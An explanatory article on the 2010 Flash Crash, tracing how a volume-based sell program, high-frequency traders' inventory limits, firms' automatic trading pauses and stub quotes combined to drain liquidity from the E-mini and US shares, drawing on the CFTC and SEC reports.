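# The 2010 Flash Crash: how individually sensible trading algorithms produced a market collapse

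## The markets of May 2010 and the course of the crash

The Flash Crash was a sudden collapse and recovery of US share and futures prices on the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010. Prices across the market, already down that day, fell another 5–6% in about four minutes and recovered most of that fall within half an hour. No news arrived in those minutes that could explain either movement. Two US regulators investigated, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs published a first account after twelve days, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and a fuller one on 30 September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). "The official report" usually means the September one.

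In May the staffs found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, though they did not completely rule them out. The evidence suggested that the market had almost run out of buyers for a few minutes. To understand how that can happen, one needs to know how an exchange matches orders.

### Order books

An exchange keeps an order book for each product, which lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell in order of price. A trader who is willing to wait adds an offer at a price she chooses, and it stays in the book as a resting order until somebody trades against it or she cancels it. To trade immediately, she sends an aggressive order, which is filled against the resting orders, starting with the best price.

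Suppose the highest resting buy order for a futures contract is at 1,120.00, and somebody sends an aggressive order to sell 90 contracts. Here are the buy orders from two invented order books.

| Price | Contracts wanted, deep book | Contracts wanted, thin book |
|---|---|---|
| 1,120.00 | 40 | 5 |
| 1,119.75 | 60 | 10 |
| 1,119.50 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,118.00 | 120 | 15 |
| 1,116.00 | 150 | 20 |
| 1,112.00 | 150 | 60 |

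In the deep book, the order takes all 40 contracts at 1,120.00 and 50 of the 60 at 1,119.75, so the price falls by a quarter of a point. In the thin book, the same order uses up 5, 10, 15 and 20 contracts at successively lower prices and sells its last 40 at 1,112.00. The price falls eight points, or 0.7%, without any new information about the contract's value.

Market depth is the quantity of resting orders on one side of the book, here 620 contracts against 110. It is a measure of liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb a trade without a large change in price. Sales can use up depth, but it can also vanish without any sales, because traders can cancel their resting orders in a fraction of a second. Cancelling is normal, and the CFTC and SEC staffs noted that most orders in the share market are cancelled without ever trading.

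A market can be illiquid even when trading is heavy. If ten traders pass the same 100 contracts around, the day's volume rises by 1,000 but the order book gets no deeper. On 6 May, 19.4 billion shares were traded, about 2.2 times the daily average of late 2009, yet liquidity was very poor.

A market order has no price limit and trades at whatever prices are available in the order book. A stop-loss order is triggered when the price falls to a level its owner has chosen, and the most common kind then becomes a market order to sell. Small investors like stop-loss orders because they cap losses when the market falls slowly. In a thin, fast-moving market, each triggered order adds a sale that may push the price down to the next trigger.

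### The products and the traders

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, the index of 500 large US companies. The contract settles in cash. Its holder gains or loses $50 for every point the price moves, so with the index around 1,100, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares. The smallest price step, or tick, was 0.25 points. The contract traded only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

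*The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Finance* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites earlier research which found that the E-mini contributed more than any other product based on US share indexes to setting prices for the market as a whole. According to the paper, the exchange published the price and size of each completed trade and the quantities of resting orders up to ten ticks either side of the last trade, but not traders' names. Ten ticks is two and a half points, or roughly 0.2% of the price, so the visible orders covered only a small part of the 5% fall that followed.

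The nearest equivalent on the share market is SPY, which in 2010 was the largest exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracked the S&P 500. An ETF is a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange like those of any company. SPY and the E-mini follow the same 500 companies, so traders can profit from a gap between their prices. If the E-mini drops by half a percent and SPY has not moved, a trader can buy the E-mini, sell SPY, and collect the difference when the two prices come back together. This trade, called cross-market arbitrage, keeps the two prices in line and, for the same reason, carries selling from one market into the other. A large sale of E-minis in Chicago soon leads to sales of SPY, or of shares in the 500 companies, in New York.

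Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers stand ready to trade with either. A market maker offers to buy slightly below the going price and to sell slightly above it, and earns the difference. Because he does not want to own what he trades, he sets an inventory limit, a maximum holding above which he sells to get back towards zero. Nobody was obliged to make a market in the E-mini, but high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms that trade very often by computer and keep their holdings close to zero, did much of this work by choice. Kirilenko and colleagues use the term only for the 16 most active accounts of this type, which did about a third of all E-mini trading in the three days before the crash.

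If a pension fund or mutual fund sold tens of thousands of contracts in one aggressive order, it would push the price down sharply, even in a deep order book. Such investors therefore use execution algorithms, which split a large order into small pieces and send them to the market over minutes or hours. The pace may depend on the time, the price or how much others are trading. The official account centres on one such program, which the regulators called the Sell Algorithm, and its pace depended only on trading volume.

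Trading in shares was more complicated than trading in futures because the same share traded on many competing exchanges with different rules. After a sharp price move, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched a share from automatic trading to a slower, partly manual auction, while other exchanges continued at full speed. Some exchanges also required their market makers to quote a buying price and a selling price all day. Market makers who did not want to trade could meet this requirement with stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept.

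### The course of 6 May

All times here are Eastern, as in New York. Much of the research uses Chicago time, which is an hour behind. Kirilenko and colleagues, for example, start their trading day at 8:30, when New York opens at 9:30. They also mislabel the start of the big sale, inserting "[CT]", for Central time, after 2:32 in a quotation from the official report. The same label appears in their summary for the LSE Business Review. If 2:32 were Central time, the sale would have begun at 3:32 in New York, 24 minutes after the E-mini had recovered. The preliminary report from the CFTC and SEC gives all times in Eastern and puts the seller's entry into the market at around 2:32.

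The September report by the CFTC and SEC staffs divides the day into five phases. Until 2:32 it was a fairly ordinary bad day. Investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. At 8:30 a.m. the European Central Bank held a press conference and did not address whether it might buy Greek government bonds, and over the day the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Greek debt rose from about $844,000 to about $938,000. Gold rose, the euro began to fall sharply soon after 1:00, and the VIX, an index of the share-price swings that option traders expect, climbed from 25.9 at the opening to 31.7 by 2:30. Order books also seemed to be thinning already. On the NYSE, the number of stocks that triggered the switch to slower trading was normal in the morning, started to rise after 1:00 and passed 200 between 2:00 and 2:30.

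At 2:32 a mutual fund company started the Sell Algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already held. HFTs, other market makers, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs bought the first of these contracts, and over nine minutes the broad market fell another 1–2%. At 2:37 and 2:38, two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for ETFs, under a rule that lets an exchange bypass another that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Brokers could still send orders to NYSE Arca directly, so it is not clear how much this reduced liquidity.

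Prices fell a further 5–6% between 2:41 and 2:45:28. By the end of that period, fewer than 1,050 contracts of resting buy orders remained in the E-mini book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The Sell Algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had about 40,000 to sell, almost forty times the buy orders left in the book. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and SPY followed.

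In the fourth phase, which lasted until about three o'clock, the market as a whole was recovering while many individual shares and ETFs traded at prices far from their normal values. Accenture, a large consulting company, had been trading near $40. At 2:47:47 the best offer to buy its shares was about $30, and seven seconds later it was a stub quote of one cent, because buyers had withdrawn all the higher offers or sellers had used them up. Within a single second some Accenture shares traded at more than $30 and others at a cent. A Vanguard ETF that holds shares from across the entire US market traded at 15 cents at 2:55:32, when the indexes had been rising for some ten minutes. Other trades took place against stub quotes on the selling side, and some buyers paid as much as $100,000 for a share.

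From about three o'clock buyers and sellers returned to individual shares as well, and most prices went back to sensible levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was close to where it had stood before the plunge. The CFTC and SEC staffs' figures for the E-mini and for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 leading companies, give the size of the fall and of the rebound:

| | E-mini | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|
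| Close on 5 May | 1,164.0 | 10,868 |
| 6 May, 2:00 | 1,143 | 10,712 |
| Low, between 2:45 and 2:47 | 1,056 | 9,873 |
| 2:50 | 1,096 | 10,232 |
| Close on 6 May | 1,122.5 | 10,520 |

At the bottom both were more than 9% below the previous day's close. They ended the day down by 3.6% and 3.2%.

### The scale of the abnormal trades

The trades cancelled that evening give the best count of those made at absurd prices. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, compared with about 118 trades a day over the previous five weeks. More than half of the 20,761 took place between 2:45 and 2:50, after the E-mini had started to recover, and 7,416 were at five cents or less, almost certainly against stub quotes. ETFs were affected most. Trades were cancelled in 227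 of the 838 ETFs then trading, and these 227 made up 70% of the securities involved.

The penny trades were a very small part of the trading during the crash. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212 million at their 2:40 prices, while some $57 billion of shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00. Most people who sold in those twenty minutes sold into a steep general fall, though about 86% of all securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. The cancellations did little for people who sold at prices between these extremes, because about 23,000 trades at 20% to 60% below the 2:40 level stood. After smaller accidents, the exchanges typically cancel trades that are at least 10% or 20% off.

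The crash consisted of a fall of the whole market that began in the E-mini and a breakdown in particular shares that came slightly later. The thin order book helps explain both. It remains to be settled why the book became so thin and whether any participant could have acted differently.

### Three claims

The usual explanation of the crash is that automated traders, each following a rule that made sense for its owner, together removed the market's ability to absorb sales. This explanation combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false.

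The claim that the trading rules were individually sensible means that each program, and each firm's decision to stop trading, served its owner's legitimate aims given what the owner could observe. This can be true even if the result for the market was terrible, and a firm's profit is not enough to prove it. The claim is harder to defend for a seller whose program ignored the price and for any trader who placed orders to deceive others, because deceit can be very profitable without being a legitimate aim.

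No participant could see what all of them were doing together. Everyone could see that prices were collapsing, but it was harder to tell, from ten ticks of an anonymous order book, whether somebody had bad news or the buyers had gone.

The claim about the remedy is that only an outside halt could stop the cascade once it had begun. This might be true even if the claim about knowledge is wrong, because a trader who understood the situation perfectly might still have been too small to stop it. The E-mini did begin to recover at the five-second halt, but bargain hunters might have been about to buy anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show that the halt ended the fall.

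## What the official trading records show

Traders in the E-mini on 6 May could not see who else was buying and selling, but regulators could look it up afterwards because the exchange keeps a detailed record of orders, trades and accounts. About 8,300 accounts were active between two and three o'clock, according to *Flash Crash Conference*, a speech given a year later by Durkin, then chief operating officer of CME Group, the exchange's parent company. Those accounts traded 28% of the day's 5.7 million contracts in that hour.

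The CFTC and SEC staffs sorted accounts by how they traded. They used the term "fundamental buyers and sellers" for accounts that took a position and kept it overnight, as mutual funds usually do. Market makers do not keep what they buy, so a large sale is not fully absorbed until the contracts reach a buyer who will keep them.

### The order and the program

A customer with 75,000 contracts to sell can pay an intermediary to handle the sale, enter orders by hand, or use an execution algorithm. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (2010), given two weeks after the crash, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler described how little work the last option takes. The customer picks an algorithm from a drop-down menu, chooses settings such as the time allowed and her maximum share of trading volume, and clicks "OK".

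The regulators did not name the seller. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, quotes a New York Times article saying that officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, and Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

Each minute, the Sell Algorithm counted the E-mini contracts that the whole market had traded over the previous minute and aimed to sell 9% of that number, continuing until it had sold all 75,000. In a hypothetical example, if 20,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next one. If volume then rose to 60,000, it would aim to sell 5,400. The calculation ignored price, so the program would sell at 1,060 just as it would at 1,120. It also ignored time, so no setting spread the sale over an hour or an afternoon.

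The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. Within the previous twelve months, the same firm had made a sale at least as large, using a combination of manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours, about fifteen times as long as the entire sale on 6 May.

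The preliminary report in May mentioned that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, and the September report by the CFTC and SEC staffs shows that they were rare. In the twelve months before 6 May, there were only two single-day sales this large or larger in the E-mini, one of them by the same firm. No trader had changed its position by as much in one day since the start of 2010.

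### Whether the rule was sensible

The decision to sell is easy to defend. Waddell & Reed explained in a statement, printed in FOW's futures trade press article *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, that its managers thought the European debt crisis had become more likely to spread to the United States. They wanted to cut the funds' exposure to shares "quickly" and believed the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. CME Group (2010) described the sale as a genuine hedge of part of a $75 billion portfolio.

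The method was also fairly ordinary. Lehalle (2013), then head of quantitative research at a French broker, considered 9% unremarkable in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*, since clients commonly ask such algorithms to follow 20% of the volume. Traders generally treat heavy volume as a sign of good liquidity, as Gensler told the senators, so a seller who keeps to a small, fixed share of it expects to do little damage. The program also slows down automatically if the market goes quiet.

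On 6 May, though, E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times its average for that half-hour, and liquidity did not rise with it. At average volume, the same rule would have taken about ten times as long to complete the sale, or more than three hours. Someone who had used this algorithm only in normal markets could well have expected a much gentler sale.

Leaving out the price is harder to defend. By 2:30, before the program had sold any contracts, the resting buy orders in the E-mini were worth $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion early that morning. The sell order was worth $4.1 billion, about one and a half times the value of those buy orders. Waddell & Reed could not have known this exactly, because the exchange published only the ten nearest price levels. But it could see the price, and its program did not take it into account. The firm also stood to lose from selling into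 a collapse, since each ten-point fall in price would reduce the value of 75,000 contracts by $37.5 million.

Suppose the firm had told the program to stop whenever the price was more than 2% below its starting level. The broad market fell 1–2% in the first nine minutes, so the limit would probably have stopped the sales at around 2:41 or shortly afterwards, as the steep part of the fall began. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the plunge, and the program could have finished selling at better prices. But nobody knew at 2:41 that the market would recover. If the fall had been the start of a real panic over Europe, a price limit would have left the firm holding shares without a hedge, which was what it wanted to avoid. A cautious manager might therefore accept a bad price to be sure of selling.

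A time limit in the form of a deadline could have made matters worse, because a program with a deadline sells faster when it falls behind. A minimum duration would have helped more. At the pace of the firm's earlier sale, the program would have sold only about 3,300 contracts by 2:45 instead of about 35,000. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), which simulates a seller with a similar 9% limit, provides some support for this. Longer gaps between the sell orders made a crash less likely at any given order size, although the modellers had no data on the real gaps and used ten seconds as a reasonable guess.

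Unlike a price limit, a minimum duration would not have left the firm permanently unhedged. The firm had also recently used a slower method. In an October speech, *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* (Gensler, 2010), the CFTC's chairman blamed a series of choices by the trader and its broker. They used an algorithm when people could have managed the sale, picked one that ignored price and time, and gave it the entire order at once, after which the order was on "auto-pilot". He asked whether brokers should have to apply price or volume limits and monitor large automated orders.

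The Sell Algorithm was only partly sensible as an individual rule. Hedging was sensible and following volume was standard practice, but running the program without a price limit or minimum duration, on a day when prices were already falling and volatile, looks careless even from the firm's own point of view.

### How market makers passed the contracts on

HFTs and other market makers probably bought most of the first contracts that the program sold. The HFTs built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. They rarely let their combined holding go beyond three or four thousand in either direction, so they were already close to their usual maximum. Their holding was less than 5% of the sale, so other buyers would have to take the rest.

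Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the HFTs aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holding. In the same four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, about 70 times the reduction and over a third of the market's volume. The price of the E-mini fell by around 3%.

The HFTs could not find enough lasting buyers, so their programs began rapidly buying contracts from one another and reselling them, which the CFTC and SEC staffs called "hot-potato" trading. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while their combined holding rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds and reached its low of 1,056.

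All 27,000 contracts in this episode changed hands at real prices, and some firms surely made or lost money on them. But the HFTs as a group bought only 200 more contracts than they sold, so by the end they had taken almost none of the selling off the market. The statement in the New York Times summary of the report that only 200 contracts were "actually" bought or sold is a misreading of this net figure.

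In his October speech Gensler compared this trading with table tennis, where a long rally is not the same as a point. The equivalent of a point is an investor buying the contract and keeping it. Joe Saluzzi, a share trader quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, complained that such trading "gives an illusion of a liquid market". Despite the enormous volume, the number of contracts that investors still held at the end of the day had not risen much, which supports his complaint.

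Kirilenko and colleagues found that the HFTs traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. A small inventory limit is sensible for a firm that earns a tiny margin on each trade and could lose it all on one bad price. But the limit also means that a firm can be extremely active and still be of little use to somebody who needs to sell 75,000 contracts.

Lehalle describes another way the same contracts could create extra volume. In his idealised picture, market makers who had bought futures hedged by selling shares. Other market makers bought many of those shares and hedged by selling futures, so part of the original sale came back to Chicago as new volume. The figures on HFTs' E-mini trading do not show how much of this took place.

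### How the Sell Algorithm reacted

All of this trading counted towards the volume that the Sell Algorithm measured. As volume rose, the program sent orders faster, even though buyers who meant to hold the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. Its first sales had therefore helped to create the volume that made it sell faster. The figures support this part of the official account in one respect, because the program did speed up. It sold about 2,600 contracts a minute before the five-second pause at 2:45:28, and roughly 7,000 a minute from then until it finished at about 2:51.

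But this means that the program sold fastest while the price was rising. CME Group emphasised this in its defence of the sale, claiming that more than half of it took place in the rally. It also calculated that the firm made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the E-mini fell most steeply. CME Group is not neutral, since the crash began on its exchange, but it had the trading records, and the first claim agrees with the regulators' figures.

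The program aimed for 9% of trading volume but ended up below 5%. One likely reason is that it based its target on the previous minute's volume, so it fell behind whenever volume was rising. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the first minute's volume is only 4.5% of the second's. The program may also have waited with resting sell orders and found too few buyers. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports an analysis by the data firm Nanex according to which the program never sold aggressively, a claim that is part of a longer dispute.

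The delay also makes it unlikely that the hot-potato burst sped up the program much before the low. The burst lasted about fifteen seconds and ended at the pause, while the program set its pace using trading volume over the previous full minute. Most of the effect of those 27,000 contracts on its pace must have come after trading resumed, when buyers were returning. The heavy trading between 2:41 and 2:44 is more likely to have sped up the program before the low, because the program had time to react to it while prices were still falling.

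The feedback can hardly explain the whole fall, because over 95% of the sales in the worst minutes came from other traders. It could still have done harm, since even a small share of the sales can be too much for a nearly empty order book.

### The missing buyers

Official figures show that between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. Every contract sold needs a buyer, so other traders had to take the remaining 30,000, at least for a while. HFTs never held more than a few thousand. Most of these contracts went to traders who will hold a position for longer than a few seconds, including arbitrageurs, and they wanted a large discount. The market fell 6.4% over these thirteen minutes, according to Gensler's October speech.

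The fundamental buyers bought about ten times as much as they had in the same thirteen minutes on the previous three days, but the sellers sold about fifteen times as much. A market can collapse even when lasting buyers buy this much more than usual, if selling exceeds their buying by enough and arrives too fast.

The Sell Algorithm made up 35,000 of the 80,000 contracts, so other fundamental sellers were responsible for about 45,000. Many of these sales seem to have come from a few large accounts. In his May testimony Gensler gave totals for the ten largest net sellers and the ten largest net buyers in each of two periods:

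| | Ten largest net sellers, contracts sold net | Ten largest net buyers, contracts bought net |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:45 | 72,186 | 51,526 |
| 2:46 to 3:00 | 67,544 | 49,180 |

The first total must include the Sell Algorithm's 35,000 contracts, which leaves about 37,000 for the other nine sellers. More surprisingly, the second row shows that the largest sellers outsold the largest buyers by about 18,000 contracts after 2:46, nearly as much as during the fall, even though the price was rising. These totals exclude smaller accounts, and Gensler said in October that fundamental buying and selling became more balanced after the pause. Still, they suggest that the direction of the price depended on how many other people were prepared to trade, as well as on the imbalance between big buyers and big sellers.

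Arbitrageurs who bought E-minis sold equal amounts of SPY or of the underlying shares, and SPY also fell by about 3% between 2:41 and the end of 2:44. By 2:45:27 it had lost more than 6% since 2:41, slightly more than the E-mini. The arbitrageurs had moved part of the shortage of buyers to a market that was much less able to bear it, as the value of the resting buy orders makes plain:

| | E-mini | SPY |
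|---|---|---|
| Early morning | Nearly $6 billion | About $275 million |
| 2:30 | $2.65 billion | $220 million |
| Around 2:45:28 | About $58 million | About $63 million (600,000 shares) |

In the morning, the E-mini's order book was about twenty times as deep as SPY's. At the bottom of the crash, it was slightly thinner than SPY's. SPY still had about a quarter of its morning buy orders, while the E-mini had less than 1% of its own.

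By then, it took little selling to move the price. According to Durkin, the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about the final half-second, on sales by several participants. Stop orders for some 400 contracts caused the last six points of that drop in five milliseconds. Those contracts were worth about $21 million, around half a percent of Waddell & Reed's order, and they pushed the price down by more than half a percent.

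Depth was also the only one of the usual measures of liquidity that gave much warning. Volume was extremely high, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed at a single tick for most of the hour. Waddell & Reed cited the narrow gap as evidence that its trades had not been disruptive. But the gap depends only on the best order on each side, so it can stay narrow even when the book has five contracts at the best price and almost nothing below them. At 2:30 the E-mini already had many more resting sell orders than buy orders, and depth then fell dramatically at about 2:45.

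### Motive and the missing comparison

The records give the time, price and size of each trade, but not the reason for it. Waddell & Reed's statement explains why it wanted to sell quickly, but not why it chose the settings it did when it had used a slower, more careful method before. Officials gave The New York Times no explanation either, beyond speculating that it was already late in the trading day. There is no public statement from the other fundamental sellers. Some may have been as worried about Greece as Waddell & Reed was, and others may have sold because the price was falling.

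That uncertainty makes it very difficult to say what would have happened without the big sale. The amounts other traders bought and sold would also have been different. Some buyers presumably came in only because prices had dropped, and some sellers for the same reason, so without the program there might have been fewer of both. Subtracting the program's 35,000 contracts therefore doesn't show that the shortage would have disappeared, even though the other fundamental sellers sold about 45,000 contracts and fundamental buyers bought 50,000.

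The CFTC and SEC staffs concluded in their report that the automated execution of a large order "can trigger" extreme price movements when the market is already under stress. In *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the report as showing that there was "no one culprit". More than half of the E-mini's depth had disappeared before the Sell Algorithm started at 2:32, so the algorithm cannot have caused that loss.

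The closest comparison is the firm's own earlier sale, which was at least as large but did not cause a comparable crash. Size alone was therefore not enough to cause the crash on 6 May. But the firm sold much more slowly the first time, and under different market conditions, so the comparison cannot show whether a slower program would have prevented the crash.

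## What trading firms told investigators about why they stopped

SEC staff interviewed trading firms to learn why they had withdrawn their orders, since the trading records showed only when the orders disappeared. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an adviser in the SEC's trading division, describes the interviews. From June to mid-August, teams of twenty or more people held interviews lasting several hours each, with three or four a day at the busiest time. They spoke to market makers in shares and options, high-frequency traders, brokers, fund managers and the exchanges. They asked each firm how it normally traded, and then what it had done on the afternoon of 6 May.

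The September report by the CFTC and SEC staffs draws on interviews with more than three dozen firms. SEC staff ran these interviews, so the answers mostly concern the breakdown in individual shares and ETFs rather than the earlier fall in the E-mini.

The firms said they chose to pull back because prices were moving too fast and they were reaching their own limits. The staff had expected to hear a lot about clashing exchange rules, such as the NYSE's switch to slower trading or two exchanges' decision to bypass NYSE Arca. In general, the firms said neither had stopped them from trading, although the number of NYSE slowdowns had worried some of them.

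This makes the answers somewhat more credible. A firm that wanted to protect its reputation could have blamed the exchanges, and the staff would have found that easy to believe. But the firms were talking to a regulator one to three months after the crash, and they had reason to describe their decisions as prudent rather than panicked. Their claims about price limits are the easier ones to check, because any limit a program had on 6 May was already in its settings. There is no similar record of what a trader was thinking when she decided not to switch the program back on.

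Trading data support part of the firms' account. According to Berman, 17 high-frequency traders (HFTs) did between 40% and 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, and HFT activity dropped considerably after 2:45. In the fifteen minutes before that, however, HFTs had become aggressive sellers on balance as prices fell. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, later called 6 May a "very profitable day" for HFTs, according to ICI, the trade association of US investment funds. A profitable firm may still have stopped out of caution, but caution does not describe everything these firms did that afternoon.

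### Why stopping was prudent

Many firms' programs stopped trading automatically when prices, losses or holdings passed a preset limit. This kind of stop, called a firm-level pause, halts only that firm's trading, not the whole market. The firm's traders and risk managers then had to decide whether it was safe to resume, and they told investigators what had worried them.

One worry was that the prices were wrong. Suppose a share is trading at $40 and a faulty data feed shows $30. A market maker's program that relies on the feed would offer shares at just above $30, and other traders would buy as many as they could within milliseconds. The program therefore needs a check that stops it when a price moves unusually fast. A false alarm costs the firm a few minutes of ordinary profit, while a missed error could ruin it, so it makes sense to set the check to go off easily.

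A real crash also triggers the safeguards that firms use against false price data. On 6 May, people did trade the E-mini and SPY at the sharply lower prices, so the safeguards removed buyers from the market even though the prices were real.

The firms had some grounds for suspicion, though. Some had noticed delays in the public feed that combines prices from all exchanges, although most firms that provide liquidity used private feeds instead. According to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Minutes of June 22, 2010 Meeting* (2010), Nasdaq's representative reported delays in trading Nasdaq-listed shares with symbols from A to L, which had led Nasdaq to bypass NYSE Arca. The NYSE's representative had seen no evidence of significant problems there. The exchanges still disagreed almost seven weeks after the crash, so a trader could hardly have settled the question in a few seconds.

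Firms that trusted the data had other reasons to stop. In a falling market, a market maker buys from people who want to sell, so she accumulates shares as their price drops. Suppose she buys 1,000 shares at $40, 1,000 at $39 and 1,000 at $38, and the price then falls to $37. She now holds 3,000 shares and has lost $6,000, although she normally earns only a cent or two per share. She approaches her inventory limit and her loss limit at the same time. Many kinds of securities were also falling together, and a number of firms told the CFTC and SEC staffs that they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

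Buying at a very low price carried a different risk, because the exchanges might cancel the trade. Exchanges cancel trades made at absurd prices, so the lower the price, the more likely a cancellation. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of a share at a steep discount and sells $1 million of E-minis to protect itself against a further market fall. If the market rises by 5% and the exchange then cancels the share purchase, the firm has lost $50,000 on the futures and has no shares to offset the loss.

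This may help explain a case that puzzled Berman. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the household goods company, were already down 23% on the day when, over the next minute, almost 500,000 of them changed hands and the loss reached 36%. He could not understand why nobody in the entire market had put up only $25 million to buy the shares at the 23% discount, given that they rose by more than 25% in the five minutes after the low.

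Buying at a discount was riskier than it looks in hindsight. Shares that started the day at $100 would have fallen to $77 and then $64, before rising 25% to $80. A buyer at $77 would have been down 17% and then, five minutes later, up about 4%. Under their usual practice, the exchanges could also cancel a purchase made at 23% below the normal price. The buyer would have kept her shares, but she could not have known that when she had to decide.

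Finally, some firms doubted that their systems could handle the number of orders and trades. A program that falls behind keeps offering to buy at prices that faster traders already know are too high. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so their traders could follow only some of their usual securities.

These are all good reasons to trade less, but weaker reasons to stop completely. The September report also describes firms that lowered their buying prices and raised their selling prices, or offered to trade smaller amounts. At the June hearing, the president of the Chicago Board Options Exchange said that option spreads had widened during the turbulence, which suggests that market makers there were still quoting but charging more for the risk. If a few market makers in each share had left an offer to buy at 20% below the last price, they would have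 had a large margin of safety, and many orders would never have reached a one-cent quote. The chance that a trade would be cancelled made even this less attractive, but the firms' accounts do not show that it would have been reckless.

### How one pause led to the next

When a market maker pauses, the sell orders it would have filled go to the firms still trading, which then reach their inventory limits sooner. The order book is also thinner, so each sale moves the price further, and the faster price move sets off the checks at other firms. They pause too, leaving even fewer firms to handle the next orders. This loop, which can happen without any firm knowing what the others are doing, is central to the CFTC and SEC staffs' explanation of the second stage of the crash.

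The loop could spread from futures to shares because many programs tracked the market as a whole. Schapiro (2010) reported in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* that firms had set many of the algorithms that provide liquidity in thousands of shares and ETFs to pull back or withdraw after an abnormal move in a broad index product. When the E-mini and SPY collapsed, such a program could stop quoting a share whose own price had barely moved. That share might then lose most of its buyers before anyone tried to sell an unusual amount of it.

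Berman compared the result to a stadium where everyone can see the field if all the spectators stand or all sit, but not if half stand and half sit. The firms' pauses had different triggers and began at different times, so whoever was still trading had to deal with the orders of those who had left.

Few of these firms had any duty to stay in the market. In the older manual markets, each share had a specialist, a trader on the exchange floor who had to provide liquidity and could not sell aggressively into a falling market. Schapiro noted that by 2010 most registered market makers had minimal duties, and many of the most active firms had not registered as market makers at all. Joseph Ratterman, chief executive of the BATS exchange, told the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee that traders follow their economic interests, so each firm decides for itself whether to stay in a market. He thought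 it better to introduce trading pauses than to expect market makers to have an extraordinary ability to withstand such price moves.

The interviews are better evidence that individual firms paused than that one firm's pause led to another's. A firm could report that a fast price move had stopped its program, but it could not report that another firm's pause had caused that move. A simple numerical model can reproduce such a chain, but the data on shares are too coarse to confirm it, because the SEC staff generally combined them by minute and Accenture lost its buyers within seconds. So it is not clear in which order the firms left, or how many would have stopped anyway because the E-mini had fallen so far.

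Joseph Mecane of NYSE Euronext told the June hearing that liquidity providers did not leave the market between 2:30 and 3:00. He was defending an exchange that some people blamed for the crash, and he may have been thinking mainly of trading on the NYSE itself, since he added that shares listed elsewhere had more price declines and more erroneous trades. His claim is hard to accept for the market as a whole, because some shares traded at one cent. That should not happen to a share while somebody is still offering to buy it at a sensible price, unless sell orders cannot reach that offer.

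### From retail brokers to one-cent trades

Small investors' orders usually do not reach an exchange. Their brokers send them to wholesalers, also called internalizers, which fill many of the orders themselves by buying or selling from their own accounts. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that on 6 May many wholesalers stopped doing this and sent most or all of the orders on to the exchanges. Each wholesaler avoided buying shares during the crash, but the exchanges received more sell orders just as their own buyers were disappearing.

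According to Schapiro, the share of trading handled by all venues that do not display their orders to the public fell from 30% to 10% at the height of the disruption. These venues include wholesalers and private trading systems known as dark pools. They may still have filled as many orders as usual, because total volume was so high. If volume had tripled, for example, 10% of the new total would equal 30% of the old one, and the exchanges would have handled all of the extra trading.

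Stop-loss orders added to the selling. Schapiro cited an estimate that falling prices triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders between 2:30 and 3:00. She calculated that if all of these orders had sold at 10% below the closing price, the difference would have cost the investors over $200 million. These orders were a small part of total trading, but they came when prices had already fallen and buyers were scarce.

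Brokers and exchanges use routing programs that send a sell order to the exchange with the highest offer to buy. Once the real offers had gone, the highest one left was often a stub quote, so the programs sent the orders there. Ratterman told the June hearing that some trading venues automatically renewed stub quotes, and so traded against one-cent offers repeatedly. A stub quote for a few hundred shares could therefore fill a long series of sell orders.

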